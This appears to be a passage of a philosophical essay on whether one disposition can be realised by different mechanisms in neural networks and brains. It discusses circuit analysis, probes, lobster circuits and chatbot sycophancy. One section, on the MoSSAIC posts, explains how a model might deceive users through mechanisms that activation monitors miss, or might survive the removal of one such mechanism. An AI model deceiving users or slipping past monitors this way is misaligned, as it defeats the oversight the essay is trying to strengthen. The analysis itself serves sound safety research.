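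Whether larger models appear to converge depends on how similarity is measured. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues challenged the original evidence. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to convergence, and corrected for this by comparing the scores with those from shuffled data. After the correction, the trend towards greater overall similarity largely disappeared. Larger models' representations still matched more closely in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were.

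*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that trained language models scored 0.612 on a common measure of overall similarity, while models with random weights scored 0.864. Much of the resemblance therefore seems to come from the models' shared design, and training made them less alike. The trained models were similar mainly in the layers that process the input, before an answer was selected. Their later processing differed much more, roughly as it does in the clock and pizza algorithms.

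Part of the disagreement is about what "the same representation" means. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the Platonic hypothesis until its defenders say which differences between representations, such as the order of units, they are ignoring. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute the conflicting results to the use of criteria at different points in a single mathematical ordering. If so, models may converge by one criterion but not by another without contradiction.

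There seems to be good evidence that as models get larger, they become more alike in which inputs they place close together internally. We can infer little about their dispositions from this, because two models could both group a request with other attempts at fraud, and one could then decline while the other helped. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similar internal structures need not even represent the same thing.

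### 45,543 explanations of one small network

A single network might also have several realisers for one ability. McCracken and colleagues report that clock and pizza circuits can coexist in one network. But finding several circuits that could explain a behaviour is much easier than showing that several circuits produce it.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a tiny network with two hidden layers of three units each. It computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The researchers tested every possible circuit in the network by removing all the other units and connections, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each unit in a circuit with a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. They found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in all.

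They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for them in the network. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network's units. The matches included both algorithms, and every match had a perfect score on interchange interventions. When they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations found by the circuit-first method rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to do several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks.

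These 45,543 explanations do not each identify a separate realiser, for two reasons. First, a circuit that can compute XOR by itself may not be what computes it in the intact network. If four people carry a piano upstairs and any three of them could have managed it, then five teams would have been sufficient (the full four and each group of three), but only the team of four carried it. Second, two labels that fit the same activations are rival descriptions of one state.

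Most of these pairs would therefore fail the strict conditions for multiple realisation, because nothing shows that they are different ways in which the network actually performs the task. But the counts do show that passing the usual tests doesn't identify the realiser. Méloux and colleagues suggest that we could either settle for explanations that predict and control behaviour or demand that an explanation justify what it leaves out. Questions about realisation require the stricter standard, because an account of how the network produces a behaviour has to include every part that helps produce it.

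### Rare words and common words

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for a similar problem in real language models. They gave five Pythia models a simple copying task. If a sequence of words contains A B C D and later repeats A B C, the model should predict D. The sequences used words at four levels of frequency, from rare to common, plus a control that mixed them. For each kind of sequence in each model, they ran an automatic search three times, deleting connections that made little difference to the output. This produced 75 circuits.

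Circuits for different levels of word frequency contained different connections, but circuits from repeated searches at one level also varied a lot. In the largest model, two circuits shared on average 38.5% of their combined connections if they came from the same level, and 36.6% if they came from different levels. The differences between levels therefore may not mean that the models copy rare and common words by different methods.

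The researchers then took the connections that appeared at all levels and added those that appeared at only one. The additions improved copying at the other levels by 81% to 97% as much as at their own. In all but the smallest model, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to close at least 99% of the gap between the universal connections and the full circuit. Slight differences between inputs seem to have determined which of the redundant connections the search selected.

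One result in the largest model fits less well. Circuits from the rarer half of the words scored 92.1% on the more common half, but circuits from the more common half scored only 71.7% on the rarer half. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the rare-word circuits being larger. They also report that swapping activations between word frequencies almost always changed the answer as predicted. This is weaker support than it seems, because the swaps failed completely in the earliest layers and worked best in later ones, where the activations may already contain the answer. A successful swap there can't show how the model found the answer.

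Still, their methods can detect a real difference. When they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, the same analysis correctly found separate circuits. So the circuits for rare and common words probably don't meet the strict conditions, and look more like different selections from one redundant mechanism.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Mahale studied GPT-2 small, an old language model, on a task in which it must work out who is receiving something. Mahale varied seven choices that competent researchers might make differently, such as how to delete a connection and how to score the result. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 yielded a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. In about 48% of the circuits, the behaviour was mainly in the early layers,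 while in 44% it was mainly in the late ones.

Mahale also asked whether the circuits got the same examples right. They agreed on 60% of examples, hardly more than expected by chance given how often each was right. Their agreement scored 0.015 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable, so they can't all be samples of one mechanism.

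This doesn't quite follow. About a third of the circuits had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and circuits at the lowest end were right only about half the time. A circuit that can't do a task doesn't realise the ability to do it. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time and agreed with each other on up to 92% of examples, so they differed mainly in their rare mistakes. Those mistakes may depend on which connections the search removed from each circuit.

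Mahale's point about chance weakens one of Bayat Makou and colleagues' results, however. Their circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in all but the smallest model. The circuits were right 88% to 96% of the time on average, so they would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated. The better evidence for a single mechanism is therefore that the connections helped at every level of word frequency. Mahale's study covers one model and one task, but it gives good reason to distrust any claim about a behaviour's location if it rests on a single search.

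### Backup heads

Redundancy also makes it harder to learn what part of a network does by removing it. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that when they disabled an important component of a language model, later components changed their contribution and made up for much of the loss. They called this the Hydra effect, and researchers also call it self-repair.

Self-repair shows that a model can keep a disposition after losing part of its causal basis, but not that the disposition had two bases all along. A hospital's backup generator doesn't power the lights while the mains supply works. In Kim's terms, the intact and damaged models have different structures, so each could have its own local identity between the disposition and its basis.

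A backup head does not automatically count as a different kind of realiser. If it copies the same name from the same earlier token, it does what the original head did from a different place in the network, and the case fails the relevance condition. The backup would count if it worked out the name in some other way.

Bayat Makou and colleagues describe two earlier studies that come closer to this. Dutta and colleagues found that when Llama-2 7B reasoned in steps, several pathways contributed the answer at the same time. Some took it from the question, and others from worked examples or from the model's own reasoning so far. If each pathway would have been enough on its own, the answer resembles a death from Paterson's vial of two poisons. Mahaut and Franzon found that models can fall into similar-looking repetition through quite different internal processes. This seems the better candidate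 for multiple realisation, because the processes differ in how they produce the repetition as well as in where the model gets its information.

### Probing a thousand networks

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think multiple realisability is a serious problem for finding goals inside networks. Two systems may pursue cheese in ways that look the same but are implemented radically differently, and one system may contain several implementations. A probe trained to detect the goal in some networks may therefore fail to detect it in others.

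Rajcic and Søgaard tested this by training up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks were to separate two clusters of points, but the clusters were in different positions. They then used linear and non-linear classifiers to predict from each network's raw weights which task it had learned, and neither kind did better than chance. They accept that the kind of classifier might explain this, but favour the deeper explanation that networks don't encode goals directly and most pairs of goals can't be distinguished using the weights.

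A very small network suggests why the shallower explanation could be right. Suppose a network multiplies its input x by w, and then multiplies the result by v:

y = v · w · x

One task is to output a number with the same sign as x, and the other is to output a number with the opposite sign. Networks that learn to keep the sign might have v = 1 and w = 2, or v = −1 and w = −2. Networks that learn to reverse it might have v = 1 and w = −2, or v = −1 and w = 2. Each weight is positive in half of the networks for either task, so neither weight alone indicates the task, and no linear probe can separate the two groups. But the product vw is positive in networks that keep the sign and negative in networks that reverse it. A non-linear probe could learn to use the product in this case. If the networks had many hidden units, which can swap places and divide the computation among themselves in very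 many ways, the probe might need far more than 1,000 examples.

Their conclusion also has a more general problem. A network's weights determine how it responds to every input. If the two groups of networks respond differently, the difference must be in the weights, whether or not a particular probe can find it. If they respond in the same way, they have the same dispositions, and the probe has missed only a fact about their training. It is also doubtful that a network which separates two clusters of points has a goal, since it doesn't choose means to an end.

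Researchers can read facts about a task from a network's weights if they know what pattern to look for. In networks trained on modular addition, Zhong and colleagues found circles in the weights that represent the numbers, and McCracken and colleagues measured which wave frequencies each unit had learned. Separately trained networks learned different frequencies in different units, but the researchers could still find the pattern because they were looking for a wave of any frequency in any unit.

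Most probes read activations instead, usually within one network. The network's units stay in the same places from one prompt to the next, so the problem in the small example doesn't arise. Rajcic and Søgaard were criticising work by Xu and Rivera, who trained classifiers on activations. A failure to read raw weights doesn't show that such classifiers must fail, but it does give a reason to expect trouble when researchers apply a probe to a different network, or to the same network after further training.

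Their point about several implementations within one system is stronger. For example, a probe that reads the state behind one of Llama's two ways of giving in to the user could easily miss the state behind the other. The remedy is to test probes on every trigger we care about, which requires knowing the triggers.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and they propose watching how agents behave in realistic simulations. This would avoid the difficulties of reading internal states, but we would learn only how agents behave in the simulated conditions. We often want to know about a model's internal states because we can't simulate every situation.

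### Plastic pawns and coconuts

*Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (McGrath and Russin, 2024) argues that studying one network can teach us about a goal even if many other systems could have realised the same goal. The paper accepts Putnam's conclusion that mental kinds are not identical to physical kinds, but denies that we can and must therefore study the mind without studying what realises it.

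Their example is chess. People can play it with plastic pieces, on a computer, or with coconuts in the sand, so being a pawn doesn't depend on shape or material. Somebody who knows the rules can ignore what the pawns are made of, but somebody trying to work out the rules by watching would learn a lot from noticing that all the pieces in the front row look alike, which suggests that they move alike. That clue might be missing with coconuts, but it would still be a good one on an ordinary board.

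McGrath and Russin use this point against Fodor and Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that neural networks could at best be "mere" implementations of the symbolic processes that psychologists already study. They reply that even if a network implements such a process, studying it may show that the process differs from what psychologists expected. Definitions of psychological abilities, unlike the rules of chess, usually leave many details open.

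They are right that the inference fails, though the chess example shows only that an implementation *can* be informative. We can learn nothing about what a network computes from the order of its hidden units, but we can learn quite a lot from whether it uses the clock or the pizza method, including which sums it will get wrong if it loses some of its circles. Differences between realisers matter for dispositions like sycophancy mainly because models that have behaved alike in every test so far may behave differently under new conditions, and their internal differences may be our best clue to when.

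### Removing one basis and leaving another

*Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities (MoSSAIC)*, a sequence of posts on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, challenges the assumption that researchers can break a model down into causal parts and use them to predict how it will behave. If the same behaviour can come from many different internal states, as in self-repair, knowing one of them may not be enough to predict or prevent it. Researchers have also found that models can produce harmful output while their activations look harmless to monitoring systems.

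The argument is strongest against claims that a model lacks a disposition or isn't acting on it. Suppose researchers find a direction in a model's activations that makes it deceive users, and a monitor later detects no activity along that direction. The model could still be deceiving users through another mechanism. Removing the direction wouldn't guarantee that the deception stops either, because other components might take over, or a different prompt might activate a mechanism that nobody has found.

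The fact that different internal workings can produce the same behaviour is not a strong general argument against looking inside models. Finding a state that plays the right causal role is still evidence that the disposition is present, even if other states could have played that role. It is also easy to overestimate how many different states could realise a disposition. Dozens of different-looking circuits in the Pythia models seem to have come from a single copying mechanism, which researchers discovered by examining the models' internals more carefully.

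If each round of training could replace the internal states that realise a model's dispositions, monitors built for the old model would need retesting on the new one. Similarly, a company that removes one cause of sycophancy should repeat its behavioural tests under every trigger it knows about before concluding that the tendency has gone.

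## Where comparison with brains holds and where it fails

Biologists have long known about degeneracy, which Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, define as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. The classic example, according to *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, is the genetic code, in which several triplets of DNA letters can specify the same amino acid. Edelman and Gally argue that degeneracy occurs at every level of biology, from genes to populations. If it is common in brains, we might expect it in neural networks too, but that depends on how varied brains are and whether networks resemble them in the relevant ways.

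### Twenty million lobster circuits

A small group of neurons in a lobster produces a rhythm that drives part of its stomach. Three types of neuron fire in bursts, always in the same order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) wanted to know how precisely an animal must tune the parts of this circuit to get the rhythm right. They built a computer model with three neurons and seven synapses, the connections through which one neuron affects another. They used five versions of the first neuron, five of the second and six of the third, which differed in how easily various ions could cross the cell's membrane. Four of the synapses had five possible strengths and three had six, starting from zero. That gave

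5 × 5 × 6 × 5^4 × 6^3 = 20,250,000

circuits. Prinz and colleagues simulated all of them and compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters.

| Requirement | Circuits that met it | Share of all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| Also within the lobsters' normal range on 15 measures of timing | 452,516 | 2.2% |
| Also within 10% of one chosen medium-speed circuit on all 15 | 633 | 0.003% |

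Strict criteria for the rhythm excluded nearly all the circuits, but the 452,516 that remained differed considerably. They included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength that the researchers tried. The seventh, from the second neuron to the third, was nearly always weak, as it is in real animals. Even among circuits with almost identical rhythms, most of the synapses varied over the full range.

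A simulation can show only which circuits could produce the rhythm. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues questioned whether real circuits vary so widely, and whether databases of models were a good way to find out. But *Inter-Animal Variability in Activity Phase Is Constrained by Synaptic Dynamics* reports that in living animals, the same neuron's conductances, which measure how easily ions flow through its channels, differ greatly from one animal to another. The variation is not random, however. In crabs, according to *Correlations in Ion Channel mRNA in Rhythmically Active Neurons*, the amount of RNA for making a given channel varied up to five-fold between cells, but the amounts for certain pairs of channels rose and fell together.

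Most of these circuits would probably fail Polger and Shapiro's conditions for multiple realisation. They contain the same types of neuron, and mostly the same connections in different strengths, much as two corkscrews might have handles of different lengths. We should expect connection strengths to vary between individual animals. Two circuits would be a better candidate if a synapse were strong in one and missing from the other, because their wiring would differ. Degeneracy is therefore a looser notion than multiple realisation, and evidence that degeneracy is common in brains is only weak evidence that multiple realisation is common too.

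Circuits or neurons that share one behaviour may still differ in other dispositions, and testing only the shared behaviour would miss these differences. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* describes 100 models of the same circuit, all with similar rhythms, and the effects of randomly changing their conductances. Every model was more robust to changes in its synapses than to changes in the neurons themselves, but some models were more robust than others. *Dimensionality reduction of neuronal degeneracy reveals two interfering physiological mechanisms* reports that scaling all of a single neuron's conductances up or down together preserves its own pattern of activity but alters its response to signals from other neurons.

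One person might also realise the same ability in different ways at different times. In 1993 Ronald Endicott pointed to evidence that different neural structures can support one psychological function after an injury, during development or when a task changes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that people who recover a function after brain damage usually perform it worse than before, so it may not be the same function. Whether it is the same depends on how we describe it. Somebody who speaks slowly after a stroke can still hold a conversation, but can no longer speak at a normal speed.

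### Hunger in people and octopuses

Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, argue that much apparent multiple realisation comes from describing minds coarsely and brains finely. Putnam could say that humans and octopuses share hunger because he ignored what they eat, how they look for it and under what conditions. Bechtel and Mundale say that if we ignored as much detail about their brains, we would count their brain states as the same too, and that if we described both the hunger and the brains in detail, we would find differences in both. Mark Couch later made a similar point about the eyes of octopuses and primates. They contain different pigments and focus light in different ways, so they respond to light differently, and what they do is similar but not the same.

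Bechtel and Mundale support their argument by pointing to how neuroscientists work. Korbinian Brodmann, who mapped the brain's surface in the early twentieth century, studied 55 species and gave corresponding areas the same numbers in each. Researchers still learn about human vision from monkeys, and they average brain scans from many people. The averages would show very little if every brain worked in its own way. This is good evidence that the brains of humans and other mammals work in similar ways, but it doesn't extend to octopuses, let alone to chatbots.

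The lobster result arises partly because the rhythm is described much more coarsely than the synapse strengths. The normal range on the 15 measures allows one cycle of the rhythm to take anywhere from 0.95 to 2.07 seconds. But this difference in detail can't explain the whole result, because Prinz and colleagues also described the rhythm much more finely and still found very different synapse strengths.

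It is also unclear what it would mean to describe minds and brains at the same grain. *What is "the grain problem"?*, a blog post, accepts that "vision", "colour vision" and "trichromatic vision" are increasingly fine psychological descriptions, but has difficulty finding a matching series for the brain. Closer examination also does not always reveal more variation between brains. John Bickle points out that fruit flies, sea slugs and mice have very different brain structures, yet all rely on the same chain of molecular signals to turn short-term memories into long-term ones. The same example could therefore look like multiple realisation at the level of brain structure and like a single realiser at the level of molecules.

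Bechtel and Mundale add that when a difference in the brain seems to make no difference to the mind, we have usually not described the mind finely enough. This is not always true of neural networks. Reordering a network's hidden units never changes its output, so no finer description of its behaviour could reveal a matching difference. Bechtel and Mundale could fairly reply that the order of the units shouldn't count as a real difference. But then we need a reason for ignoring some differences and not others, and a rule about how finely to describe the mind or behaviour doesn't provide one.

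Their remark that sameness depends on our purpose is more helpful. Grouping sycophantic people with sycophantic chatbots makes sense if we want to know who is likely to agree with a bad plan, but probably not if we want to know why they agree.

### What a replacement neuron would have to do

In an old thought experiment, somebody replaces your brain cells one by one with chips that have the same inputs and outputs, and you carry on talking as before. This is easy to imagine if a neuron only receives electrical signals and either fires or doesn't. *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (Cao, 2022) argues that neurons do far more than this, and that few other materials could do it all.

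Neurons respond to nitric oxide as well as to signals at their synapses. ATP, which supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between them. Cells called astrocytes, which aren't neurons, help to regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, such as startle responses. A neuron also changes as it works, which alters how it responds later. A replacement would have to do all of this at the right speed. The more functions it must perform, the fewer materials will be suitable, until perhaps only something very like a living cell would do.

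Cao still thinks function is what matters. The brain's pinkish-grey colour has no function. But perhaps no set of green materials could do everything a brain does. A green brain with the same functions would then be impossible, even though its colour would be irrelevant. Silicon might likewise be unable to do everything a brain does.

Cao's argument depends on how much of what neurons do counts as part of the role. Mazviita Chirimuuta, whom Cao quotes, thinks biological functions may be multiply realised at a middle level of description, where a pattern persists while its material changes, as a tornado's spiral does. Cao agrees that such descriptions would be useful but doubts that they exist for whole minds. The lobster study shows that very different settings can meet a demanding specification, but it can't settle the matter because all 20 million circuits were models of the same types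 of cell.

A coarser role may be enough for a narrow disposition. Cao is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about other realisers for very specific abilities under restricted conditions, and she counts some neural networks as fairly successful examples. Llama's tendency to adopt an answer that the user names is narrow, and its role does not involve nitric oxide. So even if Cao is right about minds, Llama's attention heads can still help to realise this tendency.

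We can infer less from coarse roles than from fine ones. Shapiro has argued that if two realisers differ in most of the properties that matter, the laws that cover both will be "numbingly dull", such as the law that mousetraps can catch mice. "Sycophantic people and sycophantic chatbots tend to agree with others" is a law of that sort. We can't infer that sycophantic chatbots want approval just because many human flatterers do. The dispute over functional emotions also concerns how much of a human role a state must fill, and the answer may be different for a desire or an emotion than for a tendency to agree.

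### Exact copies

A company can copy a network's weights exactly and run them on another machine, which nobody can do with a brain. This difference is compatible with realisation, since the copied weights realise whatever dispositions the originals did.

Copying weakens an inference from biology. When biologists measure the same neuron in many animals, each animal may have a different set of conductances. A thousand copies of Llama all have the same weights, so researchers looking for different realisers have to compare separately trained networks or look for several mechanisms inside one network. However, what they learn about one copy will apply to all the others, while biologists can't be certain that a finding about one lobster applies to another.

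### Weights that stay the same

*Conductance Ratios and Cellular Identity* points out that neurons in the crustacean stomach circuit constantly replace or modify their ion channels, yet their output remains stable. A language model's weights, by contrast, usually stay fixed while people use it. This helps anyone looking for a realiser, because the lasting basis of a disposition will be the same next month.

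But fixed weights limit which dispositions a network can realise. If a man who flatters his colleagues learns that one of them hates it, he will probably treat her differently from then on. A chatbot can make the same adjustment within a conversation, because the text affects its activations, but its original tendency returns in a new conversation with no record of the old one. If a flatterer's habit includes the power to change with experience, then on Shoemaker's account fixed weights can't realise it, though they can still realise the narrower tendency to flatter in response to a given prompt.

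How much plasticity matters depends on the timescale. Cao allows that we may be able to ignore it if we only want to reproduce what a brain does over a few hundred milliseconds, though she thinks it might affect adaptation and stability even then.

The difference also weakens an inference about robustness. A living circuit may keep its rhythm partly because its cells compensate as conditions change. Self-repair in a language model leaves the weights unchanged, so the model will be no better at compensating for damage later.

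### Hardware that serves many conversations

A brain realises a person's psychology directly, whereas a computer's hardware first has to realise the network. In a data centre, one processor may handle inputs from dozens or hundreds of users at once. Different processors may produce different parts of one reply, and the system can move data between memory locations as it works.

In *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, Shiller (2026) uses "enbrainment" for the degree to which dedicated hardware carries out the main parts of a mind's computation. In a highly enbrained system, the same components do the same job from moment to moment, no component does many very different jobs, and the components serve only that system. Human brains meet these conditions fairly well. For example, one area of the brain specialises in recognising faces, and it does this for the same person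 for years. The hardware behind the website RANDOM.ORG has a single job, turning atmospheric noise into random numbers, but many unrelated programs share it. Chatbots in data centres do badly on all three conditions.

Shiller gives several reasons why this might matter, one of which concerns what can fill a functional role. "Pattern-first" functionalists look for the right pattern of causes and effects wherever it occurs. "System-first" functionalists begin with a system that exists in its own right, and may also require that the parts filling its roles exist in their own right. A circuit of neurons seems to meet this requirement, but a variable in a computer program may not, because only the program's own record-keeping makes certain memory cells count as that variable.

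Another reason comes from Chalmers's reply to Putnam's argument that a rock implements every finite automaton. Chalmers proposed that each component of an automaton's state needs its own part of the physical system, though Shiller notes that he didn't fully endorse requiring a separate region for each. A chatbot's activations occupy particular memory cells at any given moment, but they may be in different cells a moment later.

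However, conversations can share a processor without being mixed up. Suppose a processor handles two conversations at once, with activations g in one and h in the other. It multiplies both by the same table of weights W, giving gW and hW. If a researcher changes g, gW changes but hW stays the same. She can therefore test what a state does in one conversation without affecting the other, even though the same circuits process both.

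So shared hardware doesn't block realisation for a pattern-first functionalist. A system-first functionalist has more reason to object, but the requirement seems too strict for dispositions. A wave can sink a boat even though the water in it keeps changing. Or suppose engineers moved a chatbot to a neuromorphic chip, a brain-inspired design that often keeps data next to the components that use it. If the chip computed the same function, the chatbot would become much more enbrained but would agree with its users under exactly the same conditions as before.

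Shared hardware does change which thing has the disposition. A processor running a chatbot may be forecasting the weather a minute later, so it would be odd to call the processor sycophantic. The running model is a better candidate. Shiller also mentions theories on which a person survives only as long as the physical basis of her core mental capacities does. If they are right, a chatbot that keeps changing processors may not be a single lasting individual, even if its dispositions stay the same. Shiller thinks it simpler to identify a person with the object that has these capacities than with the capacities themselves, which could be said to move from one machine to another.

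### Nothing to keep alive

According to Cao, evolution has tied the brain's processing of information closely to its metabolism, the chemistry that keeps its cells alive. A network in a data centre has no metabolism and runs on electricity that people supply.

Chatbots don't realise some states that brains do. If hunger is a state that is caused by a shortage of food and leads an animal to eat, nothing in a chatbot realises it. A chatbot may represent hunger while writing about a starving sailor, but a shortage of food doesn't cause that representation. We could define hunger's role more broadly, as a state that is caused by low energy and leads a system to get more. A robot vacuum cleaner returning to its charger would then qualify, but Bechtel and Mundale would ask what we gain by calling its state hunger.

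A network can realise sycophancy without a body, because the trigger is a user's opinion and the manifestation is a reply. But the lack of a body is another reason to be careful about attributing motives. People often flatter those who can give them something they need, such as a job or protection. A chatbot can flatter without needing anything, so its flattery is poor evidence of a need.

### Training instead of evolution

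Edelman and Gally regard degeneracy as both necessary for natural selection and an inevitable result of it. Natural selection acts on populations of organisms that reproduce over many generations, whereas training usually adjusts the weights of a single network to reduce its errors or increase its rewards. If degeneracy arose only through natural selection, its presence in brains would give us no reason to expect it in trained networks.

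Natural selection doesn't seem to be required for different circuits to produce the same behaviour. Prinz and colleagues found their 452,516 working circuits by trying every combination of settings. The later set of 100 models came from a genetic algorithm, which imitates selection, but the exhaustive search involved no selection until the researchers sorted the results. Different settings worked because a change in one part of the circuit could make up for a change in another. The same can happen among a neural network's weights. The clock and pizza networks are direct evidence that training can produce different methods for one task, so we don't need to infer this from biology.

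The difference between training and evolution may matter more for goals, at least on theories that say a state's content depends on what natural selection, or something like it, shaped the state to do. Suppose training strengthened a state in a chatbot because it led to replies that users rated highly. If training is enough like natural selection, the state might represent users' approval as a goal. Otherwise, the state would still make the chatbot agree with people, but on these theories it would not represent their approval as a goal.
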